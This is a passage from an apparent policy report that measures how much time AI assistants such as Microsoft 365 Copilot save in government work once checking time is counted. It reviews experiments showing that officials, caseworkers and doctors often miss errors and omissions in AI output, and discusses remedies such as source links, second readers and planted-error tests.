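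Different audit traditions probably explain why the best error figures come from the United States. An auditor has to reread files to find out what officials missed, and VA's inspector general does this by reopening individual claims. By contrast, AAP's *Officials turn to AI to speed up sexual assault claims* reported that Australia's National Audit Office had urged the Department of Social Services to find a faster way to process compensation claims from survivors of child sexual abuse, who had waited 16 months on average. The French inspectorates studied adoption, costs and management across the whole public sector.

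Each tool's purpose explains more of the difference between the cases than law, unions or auditors do, although four cases are too few to be sure. Canada wanted to pay veterans sooner, so it let staff use a shorter process only to approve claims. Australia's Robodebt was meant to recover money, and its shorter process produced debts. A French inspector with 36% more checks to complete will save time by accepting the summary, even when it points towards a sanction.

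## Time saved by AI assistants and time spent checking them

An inspector who accepts a model's summary without opening the file finishes sooner than one who reads both, and a manager who timed them might credit the tool with the difference. To learn how much time a tool really saves, an agency has to subtract the time that staff spend checking and repairing its output:

**Net time saved = manual time − time using the tool − checking time − (share of outputs needing repair × repair time)**

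Suppose a case manager takes 30 minutes to summarise a file like Anne Marsh's by hand. With a model, she spends 3 minutes getting a summary and 10 minutes comparing it with the questionnaire and medical letters. One summary in ten needs 15 minutes of corrections, which averages 1.5 minutes per case. The net saving is 30 − 3 − 10 − 1.5 = 15.5 minutes. If checking a long file takes 25 minutes and the other times stay the same, the saving drops to 0.5 minutes.

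If she skips the check, she also finds nothing to repair, so the tool appears to save 27 minutes. One summary in ten is still faulty, but now the fault goes into the decision. Skipping the check saves her 11.5 minutes per case, or 115 minutes for each faulty summary she lets through, assuming a check would have caught them all. If a fault leads to more than 115 minutes of staff time on later phone calls, reconsiderations and appeals, skipping the check uses more staff time than it saves, in addition to the harm to the claimant. Another team usually does that work months later, so a short trial would miss it.

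A more accurate model would add little to the time saved. If only 2% of summaries needed repair, the saving would rise from 15.5 minutes to 16.7. The agency would save much more time by making checks quicker, for instance by linking each statement to its source, or by checking less and accepting the risk.

### Three British evaluations of Copilot

Many of the published figures on time saved in government concern Microsoft 365 Copilot, a general assistant built into Word, Outlook, Teams and other office software. The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) reports on a trial across twelve public bodies. Two of those bodies also published their own evaluations: the Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026) and the Department for Business and Trade's *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025). The three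 studies probably share some participants, so their results may differ as much because of how they measured time as because of who used the tool.

| | Cross-government | Work and Pensions | Business and Trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Dates** | October to December 2024 | October 2024 to March 2025 | October to December 2024 |
| **Licences** | 20,000 | 3,549 | 1,000 |
| **Responses** | 7,115 | 1,716 users, 2,535 non-users | 300 diaries |
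| **Source of the times** | Users' estimates of their daily saving | Survey answers from users and non-users | Diary entries for each task, plus 11 observed sessions |
| **Comparison group** | None | Non-users, with statistical adjustment | Five non-users in the observed sessions |
| **Main result** | 26 minutes a day | 19 minutes a day | 1.3 hours per draft, 0.8 per research summary |

The 26 minutes comes from a single survey question. Users chose a range, from "none or less than 5 minutes" to "more than an hour", and analysts took the midpoint of each range, counting the top one as 60 minutes. That cap makes the estimate more conservative for the heaviest users. But people find it hard to estimate how long a task would have taken without the tool, and only about 36% of licence holders answered. The average over all 20,000 licences depends heavily on how much time the others saved. If they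 saved none, it would be about 9 minutes, though that is too low because roughly 80% of licence holders were active users.

In March 2026, Sir Geoffrey Clifton-Brown, the chair of the Public Accounts Committee, asked the Cabinet Office how it had calculated this "curiously specific" number (House of Commons, *AI efficiencies*, 2026). The published method explains part of the calculation. Ministers have been less careful about the figure than the evaluators. A government answer in Parallel Parliament's *Public Sector* states that tools like Copilot "save" 26 minutes but that software engineers "reported" saving 56 minutes with coding assistants, although both figures are self-reported.

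The cross-government trial included operational delivery staff, a profession that covers some caseworkers, and they were among the most satisfied users. But the survey asked about office tasks such as drafting documents and scheduling meetings, so it doesn't show whether Copilot helped anyone decide a claim.

### The 19 minutes at Work and Pensions

DWP improved on this design by also surveying staff without Copilot. Analysts compared how much time the two groups reported spending on eight routine tasks, adjusting for differences in grade, age, job and other characteristics.

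The difference was 10 minutes before any adjustment and stayed between 10 and 12 as the analysts added most of the controls. It rose to 19 when they added interest in AI. The Department for Work and Pensions explains that AI enthusiasts may spend longer on these tasks anyway, so a simple comparison would hide some of the saving. That is plausible, as users were far keener on AI than non-users. However, users answered the question about their initial interest after months with the tool, and the evaluators accept that using it may have changed how they remembered that interest. Almost half of the headline figure therefore depends on an adjustment that could be distorted.

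The 19 minutes may also not be a saving for the whole day, although the department and the press, including Markson (2026) in *Copilot trial*, have presented it as one. The estimates for the eight tasks range from 9 minutes for summarising meetings to 26 for searching for information. They average 19 minutes, so the headline figure looks like an average per task. Their sum, 155 minutes, would be hard to believe as a daily saving, because only 30% of users said that Copilot saved them over an hour. Either way, the 19 minutes can't be used to correct the cross-government figure of 26 minutes.

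A few users complained about "verification overhead". One had to check that Copilot's output was relevant, and felt it would have been better to do the work by hand. Most were more positive, and 85% rated Copilot's meeting notes as good or very good for accuracy. They were often confident because they already knew the material. Someone who attended a meeting can check the notes from memory in a minute or two, but a case manager who has never met Marsh has to read her questionnaire.

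The trial covered only central office staff. DWP gave all its staff, including those in Jobcentres, a free version of Copilot in April 2025, but the evaluation does not cover that version.

### Discarded outputs and extra tasks at Business and Trade

The Department for Business and Trade asked Copilot licence holders to keep a diary for a week in November 2024. For each task, they recorded how long it took with Copilot, how long they thought it would have taken without it, whether they used the output, and whether they would have done the task at all without the tool. The last two questions make this the most informative of the three evaluations.

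Suppose an official gets a research summary from Copilot in half an hour and estimates that writing it herself would have taken two hours. She has apparently saved 1.5 hours. If she discards the summary, she still has two hours of work to do, so the evaluators counted the half hour as a loss. In the formula, the repair time equals the time for the whole task. The evaluators also counted the half hour as a loss if she would never have written the summary without Copilot.

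| Task | Hours saved, as reported | After counting unused outputs | After also counting extra tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Summarising research** | 1.6 | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| **Drafting documents** | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| **Analysing data** | 2.0 | 1.7 | 0.6 |
| **Editing documents** | 1.7 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| **Writing an email** | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| **Scheduling** | 0.0 | −0.5 | −0.6 |

The adjustments halved the saving on research summaries, from 1.6 to 0.8 hours. About three-quarters of that reduction came from summaries that people wrote only because they had Copilot. The saving on drafting fell much less, presumably because staff had to write most of the documents anyway. Some of these averages are based on few entries, with 45 for research summaries and only 14 for scheduling tasks.

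A manager who wants to know how many hours the tool has freed is right to subtract the time spent on extra tasks, because even useful tasks take time. But counting every extra task as a pure loss is harsh, since an official who reads a summary of a report she would otherwise have ignored may give better advice.

### Faster summaries and slower spreadsheets

The evaluators knew that enthusiasm could bias the diaries, so they also watched 11 people do short, fictional work tasks, six with Copilot and five without. A second analyst marked the results without knowing who had used Copilot.

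| Task | Minutes with Copilot | Minutes without | Accuracy with (out of 5) | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Summarising two reports** | 12:37 | 41:34 | 4 | 2.5 |
| **Writing an email** | 7:30 | 7:43 | 4.3 | 4 |
| **Analysing a spreadsheet** | 25:01 | 20:33 | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| **Making a slide** | 10:47 | 18:30 | 1.5 | 5 |

The result for summaries is the most encouraging for casework, since Copilot users finished in under a third of the time and scored higher for accuracy. But only five people were compared, three in one group and two in the other, so one slow reader without Copilot could account for much of the gap. Participants were also thinking aloud while a researcher watched.

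Spreadsheet analysis was slower and less accurate with Copilot, although diary-keepers had reported substantial time savings on data analysis. Copilot users finished their slides nearly eight minutes sooner, but the slides were much less accurate, and eight minutes of corrections would cancel the saving.

The department concludes that the sessions "show similar trends" to the diaries and that bias therefore had little effect. That conclusion is fair for summaries and emails, at least in the direction of the results, but the sessions' results for spreadsheets and slides contradicted the diaries. Elsewhere, the evaluators are more cautious and treat the sessions only as a supplement to their other evidence. In both the diaries and the sessions, the time saved varies widely from task to task, so an average for "using AI" is a poor guide to any particular job.

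### What users reported about checking

Diary-keepers also compared how long quality assurance took with and without Copilot. It took less time with Copilot for 51% of emails and 48% of meeting transcripts or summaries, but longer for 30% of presentations and 29% of code reviews.

Less checking time could mean that the output was cleaner or that people read it less carefully. The published results don't separate these explanations, and they also combine users who did no checking with those who found the comparison meaningless. In interviews, users generally said they checked what Copilot gave them, but some admitted they might not review it thoroughly if they weren't going to share it. That is sensible for private notes, but a case summary can determine what a claimant receives even if only the case manager reads it.

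The department also asked whether users had come across false or misleading information that Copilot presented as fact. Of those who returned diaries, 22% said yes and 43% said no, while most of the rest were unsure or didn't answer. The 43% may have received nothing false, particularly if they used Copilot mainly to polish their own emails, or they may have missed something false. The department acknowledges that it can't tell which. If they missed false information, they spent no time correcting it, and their diaries would show larger savings than those of more careful colleagues.

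*Evaluation findings* from the Australian Government's Copilot trial, which involved more than 50 agencies, address checking time more directly. They describe perceived savings of around an hour a day on summaries, first drafts and searches, but say that verification and editing "negated some of the efficiency savings". Up to 7% of participants reported that Copilot added time to some activities. The findings don't include the number of minutes spent checking, so the formula's third term is still missing.

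### Time saved and productivity

Productivity is the amount of work of acceptable quality that staff complete in a given time. An official can save time without becoming more productive. Some of those interviewed at Business and Trade had used the time they saved for a lunchtime walk or a training session, and others had moved on to more strategic work. These uses may be good for staff, but a manager could not count on them to increase output.

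The Department for Business and Trade found no robust evidence that the time savings had improved productivity. Colleagues without Copilot hadn't noticed any improvement either, though the evaluators asked only six of them. The evaluators note that productivity was not a key aim and that they collected little data on it, so their finding doesn't prove there was no gain.

The other trials don't fill the gap. The Government Digital Service could not establish how people had spent the time they saved. At DWP, 89% of those who reported saving time said they had spent some of it on other work tasks, but the evaluation did not count what they produced. About 65% of managers in the Australian trial thought their teams had become more productive. But in one of the trial's surveys, 61% of managers could not confidently identify work that Copilot had helped to produce, so their impressions are weak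 evidence of Copilot's effect.

In his letter, Clifton-Brown also asks whether the benefits outweigh the cost of licences, training, maintenance and cyber security. Departments cannot judge this from minutes saved until someone has worked out what the minutes are worth, but they have already begun to include such savings in their budgets.

Caseworkers may find it easier than office staff to use saved time to get more done, because they often have a queue of similar cases. A case manager who saves 20 minutes on each of six claims has two hours for another one. But if she is still waiting for a physiotherapist's letter on that claim, she can't decide it any sooner, and the agency gains only if she has other useful work to do.

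### Trials with frontline staff

The best-measured times for benefits staff come from the Colorado trial, where software logged how long adjudicators took to draft their questions. The average saving was only four seconds. Magesh and colleagues found that adjudicators finished more of the easy cases in under two minutes with the tool, although the increase could have been due to chance. In complex cases, they found that the time adjudicators spent editing the draft cancelled out the time saved by not writing it.

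The formula would predict this performance if checking time rises with difficulty. This is a problem for an agency that hopes to save time on its hardest claims, which take the most hours. But the two adjudicators who said the tool often suggested new topics wrote clearly better questionnaires with it. An agency might reasonably adopt a tool to get better questions, even if it saved no time.

The tool could also create work that the drafting times didn't include. The average questionnaire grew from 3.8 questions to 4.3. The trial used past claims, so nobody had to answer the questionnaires, but in live use longer ones would give claimants and employers more to answer and adjudicators more to read. They could still save time overall if they spared everyone a second round of questions. The researchers list the number of rounds, the time to a decision and the appeal rate as measures for a later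 study.

Probation officers in England and Wales use generative AI on a much larger scale. They supervise people who have committed offences, and a tool called Justice Transcribe turns their meetings into transcripts and summaries. The Ministry of Justice's *Justice Transcribe Data* (2026) counts over 1.2 million summarised meetings between October 2025 and July 2026.

The Ministry of Justice counts the meetings but assumes the time saved in each one. According to Solicitor News' *Justice transcribes data records over 1 million probation meetings, summarised*, it multiplies the number of meetings by about 10 minutes. The ministry acknowledges that this ignores differences in the length and type of meeting, how officers use the tool and the quality of the summaries. Deputy prime minister David Lammy's claim in the ministry's *Building a faster, fairer, and more accessible system with AI* that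 25,000 hours were saved over 150,000 meetings also works out to 10 minutes per meeting. Because the time saved per meeting is fixed, the reported saving will grow with every meeting, even if officers start to spend 15 minutes correcting each summary.

The Ministry of Justice says that note-taking time fell by 75% in an early pilot. If that saved 10 minutes, officers previously spent about 13 minutes on notes and now spend a little over 3. That could be enough time to correct a summary of a meeting they have just attended, but probably not to compare it with the transcript. A colleague who takes over the case a year later would have only the notes and any recordings the service had kept.

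Outside government, *Generative AI in Action* (2026) offers a better model of measurement because it used logged times to study customer service agents at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba. After the agents received an AI assistant, their average chat time fell 5%, from 534 seconds to 508. The rate at which customers contacted customer service again within three days stayed at 0.39, so there is no sign that agents gained speed by leaving more problems unsolved. These are before-and-after averages, so other changes might have contributed. The saving is much smaller than most office workers report, but a customer chat leaves less room to save time than a long document does.

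Counting repeat contacts is an easy way to detect rework, and a benefits agency could similarly count reconsiderations and appeals. It would need a window much longer than three days, because Marsh might take weeks to challenge a decision. The count would still miss errors that claimants never learn about.

### How far the office results apply to casework

Copilot trials indicate that people like the assistant, most keep using it, and it probably speeds up at least some writing and summarising. Better-controlled research supports the last point. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) finds that generative AI reliably speeds up professional, legal and academic writing, and cites a trial in which law students finished realistic legal tasks 22% faster. The effects on quality were mixed, and such experiments often lack realism, according to the review.

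The British Copilot trials also used late-2024 software. Current models are much stronger, so the poor spreadsheets and slides may not reflect what staff would get today. Checking time still needs to be measured, because a caseworker who must confirm that nothing is missing has to read the file even if the summary is perfect.

Office workers usually know what their document should say, can choose which tasks to give the assistant, and can stop using it when it doesn't help. A case manager may have to use an AI summary of a stranger's medical history for every claim while working to a target. The office trials therefore leave out the time it takes to check a text about someone the reader doesn't know, which matters most in calculating the time saved in casework.

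### Measuring the time per correct decision

An agency could find out whether an AI assistant saves time in its own work by randomly assigning claims to be decided with or without it. Software would log all the time spent on each claim, from opening the file to issuing the decision, including checking. Reviewers who didn't know which claims had been decided with the assistant would then reopen a sample and compare the decisions with the original documents. The agency would also count the staff time later spent on corrections, reconsiderations and appeals.

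The main result would be staff time per correct decision. If a claim takes 120 minutes by hand and staff decide 90% of claims correctly, each correct decision takes 133 minutes. If the tool cuts the time per claim to 100 minutes, the agency breaks even on this measure at 75% accuracy. No benefits agency should accept such a fall in accuracy to save 20 minutes per claim, so the agency would need to publish the accuracy of both groups alongside the time.

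A third group could be asked to use the tool and compare every summary with its sources. The extra time this group took compared with ordinary users would show how much checking staff currently skip, and the difference in accuracy would show how much the extra checking helped.

Any large agency could run such a trial. If the time per claim typically varies by about an hour either side of the average, roughly 560 claims in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting a 10-minute saving. Detecting a fall in accuracy from 90% to 85% would take about 700 claims in each group. Eight reviewers would need ten weeks to recheck the 1,400 files from the two main groups, at two hours per file.

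## Whether officials notice errors in AI drafts and summaries

Checking an AI summary helps only if staff notice its faults. Researchers have studied for decades how well people in aviation and medicine notice errors made by automated systems, and since 2020 a few have run experiments with public officials. Most of those experiments gave officials scores or recommendations rather than summaries. There appears to be no published experiment in which agency staff checked AI summaries with known faults, so the best evidence comes from similar tasks.

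### Commission, omission and selective adherence

If Anne Marsh's case manager accepts the invented hip operation in the summary, she makes an error of commission, because she acts on something false. If she doesn't notice that the summary leaves out Marsh's hours of rest, she makes an error of omission. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a study of AI code auditors that reviews the research on people, attributes both kinds of error to automation bias.

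Selective adherence means following advice when it fits what one already believes. A case manager might suspect that people who can walk to the shop exaggerate their disabilities. She might then accept "walks to the shop independently" in a summary at once, but reopen the file when a summary favours the claimant. An agency that only counted how often she overruled the tool could miss this, because she might overrule it often, but nearly always to the claimant's disadvantage.

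### Experiments on scores and recommendations

*Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2021) reports the largest test with civil servants. Participants in the Netherlands played school board members who had to let one of three new teachers go. For each teacher, they saw a short written evaluation and a score from 1 to 10 predicting future performance. The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst evaluation, so participants had to choose which to believe. Half were told that an algorithm had produced the scores, and the other half that human consultants had.

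In two of the three studies, the researchers also gave the lowest-scoring teacher either a typical Dutch surname or a Moroccan one, to test for selective adherence.

| | Citizens, February 2020 | Citizens, March 2020 | Civil servants, February 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Participants** | 605 | 904 | 1,345 |
| **Followed the algorithm's score** | 11.5% | 10.8% | 4.8% |
| **Followed the consultants' score** | 11.9% | 9.5% | 8.6% |
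| **Followed a low score for a Dutch-named teacher** | Not tested | 8.6% | 8.3% |
| **Followed a low score for a Moroccan-named teacher** | Not tested | 12.3% | 5.0% |

Neither group of citizens followed the algorithm significantly more than they followed the consultants, and the civil servants followed it less. The March study found only weak evidence of selective adherence, because the result is statistically significant only if one assumes the direction of the difference in advance. The pattern was reversed among civil servants.

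The timing probably affected the civil servants' answers. The Dutch government had resigned a month earlier over a scandal in which the tax authority's algorithm treated nationality as a sign of risk in childcare benefit claims. A third of participants mentioned the case when asked for an example of a public algorithm. Among the 498 who hadn't known that public bodies used algorithms, the gap between algorithm and consultants was small enough to be due to chance. Officials may be more careful after a scandal, but nobody has tested how long that lasts.

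*‘Just like I thought’*, by Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, tested 124 Dutch police officers in 2021. The officers read about a burglary, a cash machine robbery and a stabbing, and a mock AI system recommended where to wait for the suspects. Some recommendations matched police experience, such as watching the road to the motorway after a cash machine robbery, and others contradicted it. Officers trusted the matching recommendations more, which the researchers interpret as confirmation bias rather than blind trust in AI.

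Officers' trust averaged about 5.3 out of 7 for recommendations that matched their experience and between 4.7 and 5 for those that went against it. The difference was modest, and officers still had a fair amount of trust in the conflicting advice. The scenarios had no correct answer, so the experiment couldn't measure how many mistakes officers would have caught.

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a larger experiment in 2023 with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked them to choose between pairs of applicants for a job or a loan (*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). Some worked alone, some with a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and some with a "generic" AI that favoured men and Germans. The researchers told participants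 which kind of AI they had.

Participants were equally likely to follow the fair and the discriminatory AI, and they followed neither closely. Even when the AI graded one applicant well above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Yet the discriminatory AI still changed the results. Professionals working alone slightly favoured women, while those using the discriminatory AI favoured men. So a biased tool can influence decisions even when its users often override it.

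### What carries over to summaries

In the Dutch school experiment, participants saw the score and an evaluation that contradicted it on the same screen, and about nine in ten rejected the score. A case manager with a faulty summary has to open the file to find the contrary evidence. The experiment is therefore good evidence about how officials weigh a conflict they can see, but not about whether they would find a hidden one.

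Selective adherence probably carries over to text more easily, because it depends on what officials already believe rather than on the format of the advice. Text might even make it worse, since a model can describe a claimant in a familiar way, using words the official might have chosen herself. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, calls it plausible that fluent, confident language makes people more likely to accept a wrong answer, but found no study that tested this directly.

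Officials can at least check a summary against its source, but this helps less when the two are harder to compare. A second medical review, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, reports that people defer to AI more as its output becomes harder to check.

### Caseworkers who received wrong answers from a chatbot

*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to agency casework. Between May and July 2025, 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles each answered 45 multiple-choice questions about the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), or food stamps. These caseworkers help people apply for benefits but do not decide claims. One question was whether an older client could deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment.

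A control group of 31 had no chatbot, while the other 94 saw a chatbot suggestion beside every question. The researchers had prepared correct and incorrect suggestions where needed, and varied the share that were correct from 53% to 100%. This let them measure the effect of a wrong answer separately from the quality of any particular model, so the results are less likely to go out of date.

The table covers the 35 questions for which some caseworkers saw a wrong suggestion. The last column, calculated from the published results, gives the share of suggestions that would have to be correct for caseworkers to do as well with the chatbot as without it.

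| Questions | Correct without chatbot | Correct after a right suggestion | Correct after a wrong suggestion | Chatbot accuracy needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Easy** | 75% | 85% | 30% | 81% |
| **Medium** | 54% | 79% | 22% | 56% |
| **Hard** | 22% | 68% | 13% | 17% |
| **All 35** | 38% | 73% | 18.5% | 36% |

On hard questions, even a poor chatbot would help, because caseworkers knew few of the answers themselves. On easy questions, wrong suggestions lowered accuracy more than right ones raised it. At least 60% of caseworkers who would have answered an easy question correctly on their own got it wrong after a bad suggestion. Only four of the 35 questions were easy, so the results for easy questions are rough.

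The real chatbot that inspired the experiment answered 85% of the questions correctly. If it were equally accurate at every level of difficulty, it would help a lot with hard questions and barely with easy ones. An agency could then get most of the benefit by offering such a tool only for unusual cases, if staff could identify those cases.

Caseworkers' estimates of a chatbot's accuracy had almost no relation to its true accuracy, with a correlation of 0.04, where 1 would be a perfect match. They said they followed about 70% of its suggestions, and their agreement with it did not vary significantly with its quality. This is a concern for departments that rely on staff to report a tool's faults.

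These figures may overstate how many errors would get through in an agency. The researchers asked caseworkers not to look anything up, whereas a case manager can check the rules or the file. Participants said only about half the questions resembled their daily work, and almost 37% failed a demanding attention check. The researchers kept those people in the main analysis because caseworkers also have many demands on their attention in real life. The results were similar when they were excluded.

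Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* summarizes the same trial more positively, reporting that the chatbot improved accuracy by an average of 40%. That is roughly the relative increase from 49% of all questions correct in the control group to 70% with a chatbot. But 51 of the 94 people with a chatbot had one that was at least 96% accurate. Those with the least accurate chatbots, which were right 53 to 73% of the time, improved by only 8 percentage points.

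### Experience and training

Caseworkers in the Los Angeles trial had been in the job for four years on average, and those with more experience did only slightly better. In Chen, Esposito and colleagues' *Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers*, the chatbot's developer, Nava, emphasises the benefit to newer staff. How much staff gain from the tool is a separate question from whether experienced staff reject its mistakes.

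*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study of 27 radiologists by Dratsch and colleagues in which experience helped more. The radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

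Training in AI doesn't remove the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course that covered evaluating AI output critically. The doctors diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. One group's recommendations had deliberate errors in three of the cases. That group scored 73%, against 85% for the group with sound recommendations.

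After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. If the two groups did equally well on the three cases with sound advice, the gap on the other three was about 28 points. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may still have helped. But the doctors could ignore the tool and use ordinary references, and the errors still misled them.

Other research partly supports the departments' view. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine recruited online workers for tasks they knew little about, such as predicting whether someone would reoffend. All four that found no bias tested experts on tasks suited to their work. Officials who care about a case and know the rules may well be more careful than paid participants, although the radiologists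 were also experts doing a familiar task.

All the experiments that measured accuracy after wrong advice showed people something false. Radiologists saw a wrong category, doctors a wrong diagnosis and caseworkers a wrong answer. None of them had to notice that a relevant fact was missing. Yet *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and Seddighzadeh, 2026) reports that omissions are the most common fault in AI summaries of medical records. If officials miss about half of the false statements they see, they probably miss a larger share of omissions, but nobody has measured this in casework.

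### How many faults get past a reviewer

The number of faults that get through depends on how often the tool makes them and how often reviewers miss them:

**Faults that pass = outputs × share that are faulty × share of faults that reviewers miss**

In the Home Office's asylum pilot, specialists found faults in 9% of summaries. The table compares that rate with a better tool's. Nobody has measured what share of faults reviewers miss, so the shares in the table are assumptions.

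| Per 1,000 summaries | Faulty | Reviewers notice | Reviewers miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| **9% faulty, half missed** | 90 | 45 | 45 |
| **1% faulty, 80% missed** | 10 | 2 | 8 |
| **1% faulty, all missed** | 10 | 0 | 10 |

If reviewers catch half the faulty summaries from the tool with a 9% fault rate, 4.5% of its summaries still get through with faults. With the better tool, or any other whose fault rate is below 4.5%, fewer faulty summaries get through even if reviewers notice nothing. If all faults are equally harmful, an agency that can choose between a much better model and slightly more careful reviewers should choose the better model.

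Reviewers might miss a larger share of faults when faults are rare, because they seldom see one. If 9% of summaries had faults, a case manager who reviews six a day would receive a faulty one about every two working days. If she noticed half of them, she would find one every four days, often enough to stay suspicious. If 1% had faults, she would receive a faulty one about every 17 working days. If she missed 80% of those, she would find one about every four months and check hundreds of summaries in between.

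The evidence for this effect is indirect. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says people's early experience with a system strongly shapes how they use it later, and Selten and colleagues note that automation bias occurs mainly where people have long used highly reliable systems. But in the Los Angeles trial, caseworkers with accurate chatbots were not significantly more likely to follow them than caseworkers with poor chatbots. The trial lasted only one session, and staff who use a tool for a year might behave differently.

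Counting faults can mislead when a few of them do most of the harm. Suppose 6 of the older tool's 90 faults are severe, such as leaving out a threat to an asylum applicant's life, and the other 84 are mild, such as a wrong date that affects nothing. Reviewers miss half of each, so 3 severe and 42 mild faults get through. The newer tool makes the same 6 severe faults but only 4 mild ones. If reviewers now miss 80% of each, about 5 severe and 3 mild faults get through, so the total falls but the number of severe faults rises.

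The total number of faults has fallen from 45 to 8, but the number of severe faults has risen from 3 to 5. If a severe fault does more than about 22 times as much harm as a mild one, the newer tool does more harm overall. In asylum cases, the difference in harm can easily be larger than that. The agency should measure severe faults separately and have staff search the original documents for the most important facts, whatever the summary contains.

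Reviewers can also make a correct output wrong. If they wrongly changed 2% of the 990 sound summaries from the better tool, they would add about 20 errors while catching 2. In the Los Angeles trial, caseworkers whose chatbot was at least 96% accurate still answered only 76% of questions correctly, because they rejected many good suggestions. Gosciak and colleagues call this the "AI underreliance plateau". This finding supports the argument that agencies need not check every case. It applies less to reviewers who open the transcript before changing anything, because they can see the evidence.

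### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

Asking people to commit to their own view before they see the AI's output has some of the best experimental support of the possible remedies. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which this made people less likely to over-rely on AI. An official checking a summary could read the transcript and list the main facts before she opened the model's version. She would then notice if the summary left out a fact on her list.

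Doing this for every case would use up most of the time the tool was meant to save, but an agency could do it for a random one in ten. The reported saving in the asylum pilot was 23 minutes per case. Losing all of that on a tenth of cases would reduce the average saving to about 21 minutes, and the department would regularly have summaries that someone had compared with an independent list.

Writing down a judgment before seeing the AI's output can also make people stubborn. The Dutch police officers trusted advice that matched their own judgment, so an official who has already written that an applicant isn't credible may dismiss a summary that correctly suggests otherwise. The agency could ask her to write down facts rather than a conclusion, which would give her less to defend.

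A related approach, "evaluative" AI, generally sets out the case for and against several options and leaves the choice to the user. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) tested this with people reporting illegal online content, who had to identify the legal provision that applied. When the AI was wrong, the odds of choosing the right provision were about 11 times as high with evaluative assistance as with a conventional recommendation and explanation.

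Odds differ from probability. If 30% of people had chosen correctly with the conventional tool, odds 11 times as high would mean about 82% with the evaluative one. That would be a very large improvement, though the plausible range is wide, from about 4 to 28 times the odds. The method suits a choice between rules, such as whether Marsh's walking meets the "repeatedly" test. It would not help if the model had missed the sentence about her rest.

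### Source links and explanations

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment with 2,784 people, who corrected fewer wrong AI suggestions when doing so took extra effort. Links from each statement to the original passage should therefore help staff catch invented facts, though they do little to reveal omissions, even if staff follow them. Gosciak and colleagues were still testing whether citations improve caseworkers' accuracy, and warned that staff need time and motivation to follow them.

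An explanation of the model's reasoning is a weaker substitute for a page reference. Explanations had no significant effect on the Dutch officers' trust. In *Even explanations will not help in trusting \[this\] fundamentally biased system* (2025), an experiment on predictive policing, explanations that combined text and images increased retired officers' trust in the AI but did not improve their decisions. *Trusting the Tool* reports that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the output is easy compared with doing the task alone. A page reference makes checking easier than a paragraph of reasons does.

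### Second readers

A second human reader would halve the number of missed faults if each reader caught half the faults and their mistakes were independent. Of 90 faults, about 22 would then get through instead of 45. But two officials who read the same summary under the same time pressure will tend to miss the same things. If the second missed 80% of the faults the first had missed, 36 would still get through. A second reader who starts from the file and hasn't seen the summary should be more useful, but takes longer.

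Checking with a second model is cheaper, and newer methods target omissions directly. Lin and colleagues used summaries that clinicians wrote before language models were common to train a program to recognize which sentences in a patient's notes clinicians usually include. The program flags important sentences that an AI summary doesn't cover. Two doctors reviewed flags for 25 hospital admissions without knowing which method had produced them. At least one doctor confirmed an average of 5.6 meaningful omissions per summary from the program's flags, compared with 3.3 from a method that relied on a language model throughout.

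A benefits agency could train a similar program on decisions that its staff wrote before it adopted AI. The agency would then have a good reason to keep those decisions, because later ones would reflect what the model included. The program might still miss an unusual fact that caseworkers rarely wrote about.

In *COVERAGE-TRACE*, Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) check whether a summary covers a fact by changing that fact in the source and measuring how much the probability a model assigns to the same summary rises or falls. For Marsh, the method might change "a few steps until the afternoon" to "a few steps for five minutes". If the probability barely moved, the summary probably didn't cover her hours of rest. They tested the method on 80 pairs of meeting summaries. Someone must first choose the fact to test, so the method suits facts that an agency already knows are important, such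 as how long a claimant needs to rest.

Automatic checkers also become harder to use as the AI tools they check improve, because a larger share of their flags are wrong. The more cautious of the two methods that Fox and colleagues tested caught about a quarter of clinical notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 2.7% of those without. At those rates, if 90 of 1,000 summaries had omissions, it would raise about 47 flags, 22 of them correct. If only 10 had omissions, it would raise about 29 flags, two or three of them correct, and staff might start to ignore the flags.

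A companion study, *One note in three* (2026), warns that an agency would have to recalibrate these methods on its own documents before relying on such rates. It concludes that finding omissions remains mainly a job for human reviewers. The evidence on what automatic checkers find is promising, but it does not yet show whether officials who see a flag make better decisions.

### Planted errors and more time

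The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) warned that just including a human is unlikely to stop a system from producing wrongful outcomes. Walter (2023) argued that agencies should use human overseers only where they are proven to prevent harm in the particular case. The most direct way for an agency to get that proof is to plant errors in AI drafts and summaries and see whether officials notice them.

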